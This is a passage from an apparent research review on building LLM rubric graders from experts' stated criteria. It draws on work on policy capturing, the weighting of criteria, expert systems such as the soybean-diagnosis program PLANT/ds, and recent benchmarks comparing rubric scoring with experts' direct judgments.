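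Yu and Kuncel also drew new random weights for every candidate, which removed all consistency. Average accuracy fell to 0.09, 0.16 and 0.12 in the three samples, so in two of them the psychologists did little or no better than this random weighting. Some of the psychologists' apparent inconsistency may have been disagreement among them, because each sample pooled ratings from 23 to 30 psychologists, who could each have followed a consistent policy of their own.

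### How general the result is

Samuel Wilks proved in 1938 that with enough positively correlated cues, almost any positive weights give nearly the same ranking. Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, tried to show that equal weights lose little even when the cues are unrelated. He assumed that each of k cues has a true weight equally likely to be anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75, and calculated the loss from using 0.5 for all of them. The paper gives this loss as k/96 of the variance in the outcome, but it should be k/48, because the squared error from using 0.5 averages 1/48 per cue.

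With three cues, the loss is then about 6% of the variance, out of the 81% that the true weights would explain. Wainer correctly added that the loss is the same for any range of that width, but it can be a larger share of what the cues could predict. If the true weights lie between 0 and 0.5, equal weights still lose about 6% of the variance, but the true weights explain only 25%, so the loss is a quarter of what the cues could predict. A rubric that mixes essential criteria with trivial ones resembles this second case.

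Equal weights also do worse than a person's own weights when the aim is to reproduce that person's judgment. In *An Experimental Comparison of Different Approaches to Determining Weights*, Schoemaker and Waid (1982) had 70 people evaluate hypothetical college applicants from two test scores, school grades and extracurricular activity. They obtained each person's weights by regression on overall assessments, by asking for trade-offs between attributes, by asking which of two attributes mattered more, and by having the person divide 100 points among the attributes. They then used each set of weights, and equal weights, to predict 20 new choices the same person made between applicants. The four methods produced systematically different weights but predicted the choices about equally well on average, and equal weights predicted them clearly less well.

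Wainer's and Dawes's results concern predicting outcomes, which a person's own weights may do badly anyway. Schoemaker and Waid's study predicted each person's own choices, so any information about that person's priorities helped. An engineer who wants to copy the physician should therefore ask for her weights, though it probably matters little which reasonable method he uses.

All of this assumes that the expert's policy is roughly a weighted sum. *Some Conditions Affecting the Utility of Subjectively Weighted Models in Decision Making* (1979) compared regression models of people's judgments with models built from the weights they stated. The two models made very similar predictions when people described a policy close to a weighted sum. When people described a policy in which one cue's effect depended on other cues, their accounts explained some variation in their judgments that the regression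 did not. Regression was still the most accurate overall, but reducing such an account to a list of weights could lose information that a regression can't recover.

### Do weights matter in LLM rubrics?

A rubric grader that adds up points for each criterion met is also computing a weighted sum, but its cues aren't standardized. Dawes warned that when cues have different scales, equal weights make no sense unless the cues are standardized first. Even when every criterion is pass/fail, equal points don't give the criteria equal influence. A criterion that 95% of answers meet varies less than half as much as one that 50% meet, so for the same points it has less than half the influence on the ranking.

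Three studies from late 2026 changed only the weights, keeping the criteria and the scores on each criterion fixed. *From Structure to Validity* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found almost no gain from the changes. The baseline graders chose the preferred answer in 73.2% of comparisons with one LLM as judge and 73.0% with another. Grouping the criteria into a hierarchy and weighting them within it lowered these figures by 0.6 and 1.7 percentage points. A method that gives less weight to overlapping criteria lowered one figure by 1.0 points and raised the other by 0.3.

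Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Criteria Matter*, did find a gain from weighting criteria unequally. They asked an LLM which of two criteria was more important for a given request, repeated the question for every pair in both orders, and calculated the weights that best fitted the answers. These weights raised agreement with the preferred answer on all six benchmarks, by between 1.3 and 4.2 points over equal weights. On RubricBench, for example, agreement rose from 77.1% to 79.5%. Asking the LLM to assign all the weights at once helped much less, and slightly reduced agreement on two benchmarks. Yang and colleagues chose two of their method's settings separately for each benchmark, which probably inflates its results a little.

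The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they started from different baselines. In Qian and colleagues' baseline, an LLM had already scored each criterion's importance from 1 to 5. They never tested equal weights, so they showed only that further adjustment adds little. Yang and colleagues' results are consistent with this. They tested a method that assigns coarse levels of importance and the method Qian and colleagues used for overlapping criteria. Both beat equal weights on every benchmark, but the two never differed by more than 0.9 points.

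The largest gain came from weights learned from people. In *EcomWriteBench* (Liang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), retail practitioners compared answers to online shopping tasks, such as product descriptions and replies to customers. LLMs scored the answers on up to 37 abilities, and the researchers fitted weights to the practitioners' choices. This is policy capturing with an LLM supplying the cues. On new requests, the weighted scores agreed with the practitioners in 82.5% of pairs with equal weights, 85.2% with one set of learned weights for all tasks, and 89.0% with separate learned weights for each of the 69 tasks. An LLM that gave each answer a single overall score agreed with them in 78.5%.

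Much of that gain depended on having preferences from the task being judged. When Liang and colleagues fitted the weights without that task's preferences, learned weights beat equal ones by only about 2 points, similar to the gain Yang and colleagues got without any human preferences. The comparison also somewhat favours learned weights, because it includes only pairs on which the practitioners were unanimous and counts ties as errors, and equal weights produce more ties.

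None of the three studies tested weights that experts had stated. Yang and colleagues removed their rubrics' original weights so that every method would start from the same criteria. Their figures also show only net gains. A rise of 2.4 points could mean that new weights corrected 2.4% of the verdicts and left the rest unchanged, or that they corrected 8% and made 5.6% wrong. We therefore know that better weights can improve a rubric grader by a few points, but not how much worse a grader would do if an expert misstated the weights.

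### Where wrong weights change the verdict

Leaving out an important cue reverses more pairs than misjudging its weight. For the expert with captured weights of 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, a formula using the weights she wrongly stated reversed 15% of pairs. If she had described the other cues perfectly but forgotten to mention her main one, the formula would reverse 40% of pairs with unrelated cues. It would reverse 23% if the cues all correlated at 0.5, because the others could partly stand in for the missing one. A judge who follows the prosecution on bail but talks only about the offence and the defendant would be making this mistake.

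Giving a criterion the wrong sign can be as harmful. In the physician example, the outcome had weights of 0.6 for urgency, 0.3 for completeness and −0.2 for length. A formula that weights all three equally and counts length against an answer predicts the outcome with an accuracy of 0.64, the same as the model fitted to the physician's ratings. If the formula counts length in an answer's favour, its accuracy drops to 0.40. The engineer would gain more by finding out whether length helps patients than by asking the physician to refine her points.

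Adding cues reduces reversals when the cues are positively correlated. If we split each of the four cues in the first example into five, divide its weight among them and let all twenty correlate at 0.5, the share of reversed pairs falls from 9% to 5%. With unrelated cues, the share stays at 15% however many we add, so a longer rubric doesn't help if its criteria measure unrelated things. Under equal weights, a long list can also introduce errors. In an example from Yang and colleagues, an answer that names the wrong capital of France beats a correct one because it has a heading and a friendly closing.

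Wrong weights change the verdicts most when the cues are negatively correlated. Suppose a physician gives completeness twice as much weight as brevity, while her grader does the reverse. These cues are negatively correlated because complete answers tend to be long.

| Correlation between the two cues | Correlation between the scores | Pairs in opposite order |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.93 | 12% |
| 0 | 0.80 | 20% |
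| −0.5 | 0.50 | 33% |
| −0.8 | 0.00 | 50% |

In the last row, the grader's ranking has nothing to do with the physician's, although both reward the same two qualities.

The reversals are also concentrated among close comparisons. For the expert whose stated weights give a correlation of 0.89 with her captured ones, the stated weights reverse the order of two answers only about 2% of the time when the gap between them is one standard deviation of the gaps across pairs. When the gap is a tenth as large, they reverse the order 42% of the time. A company's grader may therefore easily tell a good chatbot from a bad one but be unreliable for choosing between two versions of the good one.

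Criteria conflict more often when the choice is among the best options, because the options that are worse on every criterion have been removed. Dawes describes how researchers helped Denver choose a police bullet in the 1970s. Officials couldn't agree on how to weight stopping power, injury and danger to bystanders, so the researchers weighted them equally and found a bullet that was better than the standard one in all three respects. All but eight of the bullets were inferior to some other bullet, and Dawes points out that any weighting would have picked one of those eight. But which one it picked would depend on the weights.

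Training a chatbot on a grader's scores is a similar search for the best-scoring answers. Yang and colleagues trained three small LLMs this way, once with equal weights and once with weights derived from their comparisons. One of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, started with a length-adjusted win rate of 30.1% on the AlpacaEval benchmark. Training with equal weights raised it to 33.8%, and training with the comparison-based weights raised it to 37.7%. The difference was smaller on Arena-Hard, another benchmark, with 56.9% for equal weights and 58.1% for the comparison-based weights.

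## What programs built from experts' spoken reasoning achieved before LLMs

In the 1960s researchers began to record experts talking through cases and to turn what they said into computer programs rather than lists of weights. By the 1980s programs that stored an expert's knowledge as rules were known as expert systems, and a small industry was trying to sell them. Their builders had the same problem as the engineer with his physician, and a few measured how well their programs worked.

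### From a tape recorder to a program

A verbal protocol is a record of someone thinking aloud. Suppose the physician reads a chatbot's answer and says, "Chest pain. Does it tell him to call an ambulance? No, it says book an appointment. That's a fail." The engineer could turn this into a rule that rates an answer 2 or lower if the patient has chest pain and the answer doesn't mention emergency care. After enough cases, he would have a chain of such rules. Psychologists call this a process-tracing model because it is meant to follow the steps to a judgment as well as predict the judgment.

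In 1962, Geoffrey Clarkson published an early example, a program modeled on a bank officer who chose stocks for trust accounts. Clarkson interviewed the officer, studied his past decisions and had him think aloud while he picked portfolios. He then wrote the program to put each account and each stock through a series of tests. For four accounts, it chose mostly the same stocks as the officer. The match is impressive, but it covers one officer and so few accounts, and Clarkson had used the officer's past decisions as well as his words.

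Benjamin Kleinmuntz (1963) built a program from an expert's spoken reasoning about the MMPI, the personality questionnaire in Goldberg's study. Experienced MMPI readers sorted the profiles of college students, whose actual adjustment was known, by how well adjusted they seemed. Kleinmuntz recorded the most accurate reader thinking aloud and turned the tapes into a program, which did about as well as the expert on new groups of students. But he had also improved the rules by checking them against the students' actual adjustment, so some of the program's accuracy came from outcome data that an engineer with only an expert's explanation doesn't have.

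*Simulation of a Psychological Decision Process in Personnel Selection* describes a more ambitious program, which had to produce both a psychologist's comments on applicants for clerical jobs and the hiring recommendations. Few builders of LLM graders check both, although the HealthBench comparison showed how often a clinician and an LLM reach the same verdict for different reasons.

### Thinking aloud and explaining afterwards

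Whether such recordings deserve any trust depends on what the researcher asks for, according to Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*. They proposed that people can report the information they are attending to at the time, which sits in short-term memory. They distinguished three levels of report:

- **Level 1:** the person says aloud what is already in her mind as words.
- **Level 2:** she puts something into words that she had in another form, such as an image.
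- **Level 3:** she selects, explains or infers, because the question asks for something she would not otherwise have attended to.

Ericsson and Simon argued that only the third level changes the thinking it is supposed to reveal. Asking for reasons, as builders do when they collect rationales, usually falls at this level. So does asking a general question at the end of a long session, such as "How did you do these tasks?" By then the person remembers little about any one case, and steps she has repeated many times may have become automatic, leaving little to remember, so she has to infer an answer. Ericsson and Simon thought this explained the poor self-reports that Nisbett and Wilson had collected.

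They also gave a way to tell a memory from an inference. If a researcher asks someone whether she broke a problem into smaller goals, a plain "yes" is weak evidence, since she could say it without remembering anything. The evidence is much stronger if she immediately names a particular goal that fits both the problem and the other evidence of how she solved it. Similarly, the engineer learns less from "I check for urgency" than from the physician's remark about the missing ambulance.

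*A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis* (2000) found that people who thought aloud while deciding produced more material than people who reported afterwards, and that their reports gave more insight into the steps of the decision. The additional material doesn't necessarily make the reports more accurate, however, and thinking aloud can affect the reasoning it is meant to record. It tends to slow people down, and it can change how accurately they do something as simple as addition.

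### Rules against regressions

In a 1983 experiment, Larcker and Lessig had 31 people decide whether to buy each of 45 stocks, using six cues, and then explain how they had decided. The researchers built two models of each person, a process-tracing model based on the explanation and a regression model fitted to the decisions. The process-tracing models reproduced the decisions better.

Reilly and Doherty found the opposite when they asked students for weights. The result is also surprising on Ericsson and Simon's account, because these people explained themselves only after the session. The form of the answer may have made the difference, because people can state a cut-off rule in an explanation but not by dividing 100 points. Cut-off rules also suit a choice between buying and not buying better than they suit a rating from 1 to 10. The explanations and the regressions still gave related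 pictures of which cues mattered.

Einhorn, Don Kleinmuntz and Benjamin Kleinmuntz had argued in 1979 that the two kinds of model can describe the same judge at different levels of detail. A judge who considers cues one at a time, letting a strong point make up for a weak one, will describe a series of steps, yet a weighted sum will fit her ratings well. This may be what happened with Hoffman's Psychologist D, whose complicated account of his own reasoning did slightly worse than a plain sum.

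The extra detail in an expert system may do little to improve predictions of outcomes. Lehner and Adelman (1990), in *Behavioural decision theory and it's implication for knowledge engineering*, cite an experiment in which a simple weighted sum forecast hail as well as an expert system did. However, the forecasters had only limited information, so there was little for more elaborate reasoning to use.

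### Soybean diseases

The best-known comparison between experts' stated reasoning and their judgments comes from plant pathology. Ryszard Michalski, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, and his colleagues built a program called PLANT/ds to diagnose soybean diseases. They gave it two alternative sets of rules. They wrote one set from plant pathologists' descriptions of how they make a diagnosis. A learning program derived the other from a few hundred cases that pathologists had diagnosed. The second method, rule induction, resembles policy capturing, except that it produces if-then rules instead of weights.

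In 1983, Michalski, Davis and colleagues reported in *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois* how both sets of rules performed on 340 cases. The system, PLANT/ds, could list several possible diseases for a plant, with the best match first.

| Result on 340 cases | Rules from pathologists' descriptions | Rules induced from diagnosed cases |
|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis correct | 71.8% | 97.6% |
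| Correct diagnosis somewhere on the list | 96.9% | 100% |
| No diagnosis | 2.1% | 0% |
| Average number of diagnoses listed | 2.90 | 2.64 |

With the pathologists' own rules, the program nearly always listed the right disease, but in about a quarter of cases it ranked another disease first. The descriptions evidently contained most of the relevant symptoms. The errors were in the ranking, which depends on how the program combines the symptoms.

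The pathologists were only partly responsible for that. They distinguished essential symptoms from ones that merely supported a diagnosis, and Michalski and colleagues turned the distinction into numbers by assuming that essential symptoms should count for 80% of a disease's score and supporting ones for 20%. The program took the average within each group.

In one example, a plant has mildew on the upper surface of its leaves in August. It meets all three essential conditions for powdery mildew and one of the two supporting ones, so powdery mildew scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. Downy mildew should appear on the lower surface, so the plant fails one of the seven essential conditions for that disease. It meets the other six and one of the two supporting ones, so downy mildew scores 0.8 × 0.86 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.79, which is close enough to the top score for the program to list it as an alternative.

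Yet in the description behind the rule, the pathologists had said that if any essential symptom is missing, the disease probably isn't downy mildew. The engineers also tried following this more literally by using the lowest value in each group instead of the average, which would have given downy mildew a score of zero. They found that averaging worked better for the pathologists' rules. Perhaps the pathologists were less strict in practice than in their descriptions, or perhaps the records of symptoms contained too many errors for a strict rule.

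An earlier test gave a similar result. Michie (1985), in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, reports that rules from Barry Jacobsen, a specialist in soybean diseases, diagnosed 83% of 376 new cases correctly, while rules induced by a computer got all but one right. Jacobsen worked hard to improve his rules and raised their accuracy to 93%, then gave up and adopted the computer's rules as his own reference material. He could evidently recognise a good set of rules more easily than he could write one, much as Harries's doctors could often pick out their own policies.

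The induced rules came from cases like those in the test, so they could reflect any accidents in how people had collected the cases. That gave them an advantage unrelated to how well the experts knew their own reasoning. *Soybean data explanation* (Bloedorn, 1992) includes notes by Marion Edwards, who tried to repeat the comparison with a public copy of the data. She couldn't reproduce the published results, but her copy differed from the original and contained obvious errors, so her failure is weak evidence against the original figures.

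Her notes are more informative about individual rules. The experts' rule for rhizoctonia root rot required below-normal rainfall, but all ten cases in the public file had above-normal rainfall. In a second file, from Michalski's group, only one case in 17 had below-normal rainfall. The rule seems to have had the rainfall condition backwards, whether the mistake was made by the pathologist or by the person who wrote the rule. For another disease, phyllosticta leaf spot, the experts' rule and the induced rule had opposite rainfall conditions. The public file fitted the induced rule, while the second file fitted the experts' rule. The learning program may have picked up an error in the data that the pathologists' description would have avoided.

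### What knowledge engineers concluded

The people who interviewed experts and wrote expert systems called themselves knowledge engineers. Michie recalls that they took experts at their word partly because the experts were so confident they could state their rules. Nearly ten years after the first laboratory demonstrations, he thought that ten systems at most were earning money. Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of the field, had called the difficulty of getting knowledge out of experts the field's bottleneck.

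Michie went further and reported that tests at his Edinburgh laboratory had shown conclusively that the more complex a skill is, the smaller the share of it an expert can put into words. He recommended asking experts for examples instead, like those a master uses to teach an apprentice. The expert decides a series of well-chosen cases, the computer infers rules from them, and the expert criticises the rules and supplies new cases until she is satisfied. Michie had a stake in this advice, since his laboratory had developed the method into a commercial product. Expert systems could also have sold badly for other reasons, such as cost, but the soybean results are consistent with his claim.

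He thought engineers still needed to interview experts, because somebody had to tell the learning program what to measure. Experts could do this easily, although, like the Plymouth doctors, they often named measurements that turned out to be unnecessary.

Drawing on research on judgment, Lehner and Adelman similarly advised engineers to interview experts about which factors matter, but not to trust how experts weigh them. They also warned that when experts state a rule such as "if you see A, conclude B with certainty 0.8", they tend to ignore how common B is, so they may offer the same rule whether B is rare or common.

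For example, suppose a symptom appears in 80% of plants with a disease and 20% of plants without it. If half the plants in a field are diseased, a plant with the symptom has an 80% chance of having the disease. If only 5% are diseased, the chance is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.19), or about 17%. A pathologist who mostly sees sick plants could therefore give a rule that works for her own cases but is badly wrong where the disease is rare. Similarly, a physician who has rated only a chatbot's worst answers could give a rule that is badly wrong for its other answers.

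Lehner and Adelman limited their advice to systems meant to judge as accurately as possible. They thought it was much less relevant to emulating a particular expert, which is the aim of many LLM graders. The soybean comparison suggests that examples can beat descriptions for emulation too, because the learning program imitated the pathologists' own diagnoses. But if different pathologists supplied the descriptions and the diagnoses, some of the examples' advantage would reflect disagreement between colleagues.

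### Gaps that the old programs could not fill

An engineer who pastes a physician's account into a prompt is still taking rules from an expert's words. If the physician leaves out a cue or gets its direction wrong, the instructions will be wrong in the same way as the rule for root rot. An LLM differs from the earlier programs in how it handles what the physician didn't say.

PLANT/ds had no information about soybeans, or even the calendar, beyond what its engineers had written. One condition for purple seed stain was that the disease appeared in September or October. Under strict logic, a plant that fell ill in August would have failed the whole rule, so the engineers added a numerical scale that treated August as close to September. An LLM doesn't need such a scale, and it can also recognise advice to seek urgent care in wording that nobody listed. It might even catch a dangerous drug interaction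 that the physician forgot to mention. Some of the old programs' errors came from rigid rules like the one for purple seed stain, so their accuracy is a poor guide to how well an LLM would do with the same descriptions.

The same ability makes an LLM's errors harder to trace. When PLANT/ds put the wrong disease first, an engineer could trace the score to a particular condition and ask the pathologist about it. Jacobsen could inspect and revise his rules because they contained everything the program used. If an LLM grader rates a bad answer highly, the fault may lie in the physician's account or in the LLM's own criteria for a good answer, and a reader can't tell which from the rating alone.

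## LLM graders given criteria that experts wrote in advance

A rubric restores some of the traceability that engineers lost when they moved from expert systems to LLMs. The expert writes her criteria before she sees any answers, and anyone who doubts a score can look up the LLM's verdict on each criterion.

For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), 182 professionals in law and finance wrote 19,356 criteria for 1,100 questions of the kind that they or their clients might ask. Each question has 10 to 30 yes-or-no criteria. The expert first decides how serious a criterion is, on six levels from critically important to critically detrimental, and then gives it between −10 and 10 points. Negative points are for things an answer should not do, such as discussing an irrelevant section of the tax code. HealthBench uses the same system.

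An answer's score is the points it earns divided by the maximum possible. Suppose a physician writes four criteria for a question from a man with chest pain, and the grader applies them to two answers.

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells him to call an ambulance | 10 | Yes | No |
| Lists warning signs, such as breathlessness | 5 | No | Yes |
| Uses plain language | 2 | Yes | Yes |
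| Recommends a dose of a prescription drug | −8 | Yes | No |
| Score (out of 17) | | 4 (0.24) | 7 (0.41) |

The grader could get all eight verdicts right and still rate B higher. The physician would probably prefer A, because it gets the man to hospital, even though she agrees with the grader on every criterion.

### Agreement on criteria and on the overall verdict

The best-known checks of professional rubric graders measure agreement on individual criteria. For PRBench, two experts and several LLMs judged whether answers to 101 questions met the criteria for each question. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-4.1 agreed with the experts at 0.605 on average, and the experts agreed with each other at 0.589. Claude Haiku 4.5's agreement with the experts was a little lower, at 0.535. Borgohain and Mariathas report that for HealthBench, physicians agreed with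 one another at rates between 55% and 75%, and the LLM grader agreed with physicians in the same range.

So an LLM can decide whether an answer meets an expert's criterion about as well as a second expert can. This doesn't show whether the total score matches the verdict the expert would have given without a rubric. Akyürek and colleagues also asked independent experts whether each criterion was valid and found 93.9% agreement, but experts can approve every criterion without noticing that others are missing.

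Total scores can also agree more closely than scores on individual criteria, because unrelated mistakes on 17 criteria partly cancel out when added together. This canceling can't make up for a missing criterion.

Researchers have checked overall verdicts less often, and with worse results. For *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three experts compared two models' outputs in each of 100 examples. The best LLM judge, GPT-5-Thinking, chose the output that most of the experts preferred in 75.3% of cases, compared with about 50% for guessing. A majority vote of three LLMs did worse, at 69.2%, though the margin of error was wide. When experts said that an output failed a criterion, the LLMs agreed 89% to 98% of the time. But the LLMs were stricter than the experts overall, perhaps because they treated partly met criteria as unmet.

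Yifei, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *RESEARCHQA*, measured how much a rubric improves an LLM judge's agreement with experts. Their annotators, nearly all of them PhD students, compared answers to research questions in their own fields. Two annotators agreed on the better answer 84% of the time. An LLM that just picked the better answer agreed with them 71% of the time, and this rose to 74% when it also considered how well each answer covered a rubric. The rubrics closed only about a quarter of the 13-point gap, although the annotators thought that 87% of the rubric items deserved at least a sentence in an answer. An LLM wrote the rubrics, mostly from review articles, so criteria written by the annotators themselves might have helped more.

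### Fifty-one lawyers and thirty tasks

A more direct test is to have experts judge the same kind of work with and without a rubric. For *JUDGMENTBENCH*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience. The researchers took 30 tasks, such as outlining a reply to a motion or revising an indemnification clause, from a private collection belonging to the legal AI company Harvey. Each task came with a rubric that legal experts had written and other experts had reviewed.

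The researchers needed a correct order to check the lawyers' judgments against, so they instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to do each task at three levels of quality: excellent, good and intermediate. The instructions covered six aspects of the work, including analytical depth, precision and nuance. Each lawyer alternated between two methods from task to task. On one task, the lawyer scored all three versions with the rubric, and on the next, the lawyer picked the better version in each pair, which is known as comparative judgment. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

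| | Comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of the lawyers' pooled order with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Share of single judgments that matched the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |
| Correlation of GPT-5.4's order with the lawyers' | 0.375 | 0.200 |
| Correlation of GPT-5.4-mini's order with the lawyers' | 0.611 | 0.242 |

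The correlations are averages over the 30 tasks. Each task has only three versions to rank, so its correlation can take only a few values, from 1 for the right order to −1 for the reverse. Random rankings would typically give an average within about 0.13 of zero, so 0.150 is hard to distinguish from chance.

Pooling explains why the first two rows show a nearly perfect 0.908 for comparisons but also only 66.9%. Each pair of levels within a task received about 17 comparisons. If each comparison is right 67% of the time and the lawyers err independently, the majority will be right about 93% of the time. The lawyers' pooled preference was therefore a strong guide to the intended quality, even though any one lawyer's preference was a fairly weak one. Pooling doesn't improve rubric scores in the same way, because every lawyer who uses a rubric works from the same incomplete list.

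The last two rows compare LLMs with lawyers who used the same method. GPT-5.4's rubric scores ranked the versions in an order that correlated only weakly with the order from the lawyers' rubric scores. Its comparisons matched theirs somewhat better. These correlations are too coarse for the smaller model's lead over GPT-5.4 to mean much. But all eight LLMs tested recovered the intended order more often by comparing than by scoring.

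The rubrics seem to have done badly because their criteria missed most of what distinguished the versions. When Yang, Chen and colleagues looked at single criteria, about three quarters of the comparisons between versions were ties. For example, two memos can both earn the points for identifying the clause that a client needs to worry about, even if one explains its consequences far better. When scores on a criterion did differ, the better version usually got more points. Total scores varied widely, so the problem was not that every version got nearly full marks.

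The most serious of the study's three weaknesses is that the higher-quality version was also the longer one in 99.3% of the comparisons. To test the effect of length, the researchers had Claude rewrite the weaker version to be longer than the better one, and 12 of the lawyers judged 300 of their earlier pairs again. They preferred the excellent version 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3%.

Suppose length helps the longer version by L and other qualities help the better version by Q, both in percentage points. Then

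50 + Q + L = 70.3

50 + Q − L = 43.7

Solving the two equations gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0, so length accounts for about two thirds of the lawyers' original preference above chance. With length balanced, they would have preferred the excellent version about 57% of the time, not far above the rubrics' 54.2%. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because nobody rescored the lengthened versions with the rubrics. Preferring length is also partly reasonable, since a legal memo that covers more exceptions will be longer. Lawyers who always chose the longer version would have matched the intended order 99% of the time in the original study, far more often than the actual lawyers did.

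The second weakness is that the "correct" order is only what Claude was told to produce. When the researchers asked GPT-5.4 to pick the better of two versions, it chose the one with the higher intended level only about two thirds of the time. If a memo meant to be intermediate contained everything the client needed, a rubric that ranked it first was arguably right. All six qualities also rose and fell together, whereas a real associate's memo might be thorough but unclear.

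Finally, Yang, Chen and colleagues accept that different rubrics might have done better. Review by other experts doesn't establish that a rubric's total scores track quality. Comparisons' lead over rubrics was also smallest among the most senior lawyers, whose judgment a company would most want to copy.

Even so, when the lawyers applied these rubrics themselves, they got a ranking almost unrelated to the one from their colleagues' direct comparisons. An LLM that reproduced every lawyer's verdict on every criterion would have produced the same poor ranking.

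Comparisons don't explain why one memo is better. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of automated grading for legal answers, still recommends rubrics for exams, where a candidate is entitled to reasons. Nagl finds that a task-specific rubric does more than anything else to bring an LLM's grades closer to human ones. But studies compare the LLM with different standards and rarely report how well the human graders agree with one another. The choice of standard matters a great deal. When 17 American law professors graded the same essays in 1968, a single professor's grade had a reliability of 0.58, while the average of all 17 grades had a reliability of 0.96.

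### Conventions that the criteria leave out

Graded scales leave more unspecified than yes-or-no criteria do. If the physician rates clarity from 1 to 5, a grader needs a definition of what counts as a 4. Experienced raters may share one that nobody has written down.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found signs of such unwritten conventions. They gave the same criteria to LLMs from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek and to two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer without an explanation. The models judged essays by language learners, chatbot replies, dialogues and other material from seven benchmarks with human ratings. The researchers divided this material into nine sets, seven of which used mainly graded scales.

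On all seven sets, the automated judges agreed with one another more than with the human ratings. For the essays, average agreement was 0.38 among the judges and 0.18 between judges and humans. For one collection of chatbot replies, the figures were 0.66 and 0.31. On six of the seven sets, the LLMs and one of the decision models, Jev, gave lower ratings than people did. Human raters gave the essays a 4 or 5 in 36% of their ratings, while Jev and each of the LLMs did so in no more than about 4% of theirs.

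One possible explanation is that teachers don't read the scale literally. The top level for grammar described the writing as native-like. A teacher might give that level to a student who writes very well for a learner, while an LLM that takes the words literally would almost never award it. The teacher's convention is part of the expert judgment, but it isn't written in the criterion.

Rao and Callison-Burch call this account exploratory because they inferred the possible conventions from the judges' errors and did not test them. The LLMs may also avoid giving top marks for other reasons, or may have learned the same habits in training. The judges were given the researchers' versions of the rubrics, whereas the human raters had each benchmark's original instructions, so some conventions may appear only in those instructions.

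The human ratings were noisy as well. On four of the six sets where the researchers could check, the judges agreed with the human ratings at least as well as one rater agreed with the others. The essays were the clearest exception, since raters agreed with one another at 0.50 and the judges reached only 0.18. But the second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, came close to human performance on the essays, giving exactly the right level 51.0% of the time, while a typical rater matched the others 51.4% of the time. Nobody knows why it did so much better than the other judges. The written criteria may have been sufficient, or the Decider may have learned the conventions from the human ratings in its training data.

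How much a missing convention matters depends on what the grader is used for. A grader that rates every essay one level too low still ranks them correctly, but if a school used level 4 as the pass mark, it would fail every essay that deserved a 4.

Adding more LLMs is unlikely to reveal a grader's errors. Rao and Callison-Burch selected the graded verdicts that Jev got wrong with the most confidence, and found that the LLMs gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 50%. More expensive LLMs and longer reasoning made little difference. A company that checked its grader against four others could find that nearly all of them agreed on verdicts its experts would reject.

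### Clarifying a rubric without asking people

Disagreement among LLMs might still help identify badly worded criteria. If five LLMs interpret a criterion differently, an engineer could have it rewritten until the LLMs agree, without paying for more of the physician's time.

Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested this idea with five LLM judges and three datasets (news summaries, HealthBench, and replies in conversations). They split each rubric into small parts and found the parts the judges disagreed on most. Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote those parts, using examples of the disagreement but no human ratings. As a control, it rewrote the same number of other parts in the same way.

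On the news summaries, agreement among the judges rose from 0.577 to 0.646. It was 0.572 after the control edits, so the rise came from editing the disputed parts specifically. Agreement with the human experts did not detectably change (0.501 before, 0.494 after). On the other two datasets, agreement among the judges didn't rise by the 0.05 that Han and Kim had set in advance as a meaningful effect, and agreement with people didn't change significantly. On all three datasets, the judges agreed with people slightly less after edits to the disputed parts than after the control edits, but each difference was small enough to be chance.

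The likely reason is that when a criterion has two possible meanings, a rewrite can settle on one, but the LLMs' disagreement doesn't show which one the experts meant. If the physician's criterion is "gives timely advice on seeing a doctor", one LLM may look for a deadline and another for advice near the top of the answer. An editor can rewrite the criterion so that both look for a deadline, but if the physician meant the position in the answer, the LLMs will then agree with each other and both be wrong. Han and Kim suggest using the disagreement to find unclear criteria and a small number of human ratings to decide what those criteria mean.

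Better wording may not help much on HealthBench. Han and Kim's edits affected only 15% of the cases there, and Borgohain and Mariathas found that the criterion physicians were applying explained only about 4% to 7% of the variation in whether they disagreed. The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when a conversation lacked context or contained an ambiguous phrase. Genuine medical uncertainty made no difference, perhaps because physicians agree about when medicine has no clear answer. Missing information explained only around 3% of the total variation, so most disagreement between physicians remains unexplained.

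### What experts omit and what LLMs misread

A rubric grader can fail because the criteria are incomplete or because the LLM misapplies them. Changing the criteria while keeping the LLM the same can separate these two causes. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this in *RubricBench* with 1,147 pairs of answers. Human annotators had written criteria for each request without seeing the answers. Each LLM judged which answer was better with no rubric, with criteria it wrote itself, and with the human criteria.

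| LLM | No rubric | Its own criteria | Human criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

All seven LLMs in the study scored 22 to 28 percentage points higher with human-written criteria than with their own. Some did worse than chance without a rubric because the researchers had chosen difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer was longer or better formatted. The gap between human and LLM criteria would probably be smaller on ordinary answers.

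The LLMs' lists of criteria were often long and irrelevant. Across five methods of generating criteria, the lists included between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, and more than half of the LLMs' criteria matched nothing on the human list. One request was for the savings on "120000 for 30 year", with no interest rate given. The human criteria rewarded asking for the rate, but the LLM's criteria rewarded correct arithmetic, so the LLM preferred an answer that had made up a rate of 3%.

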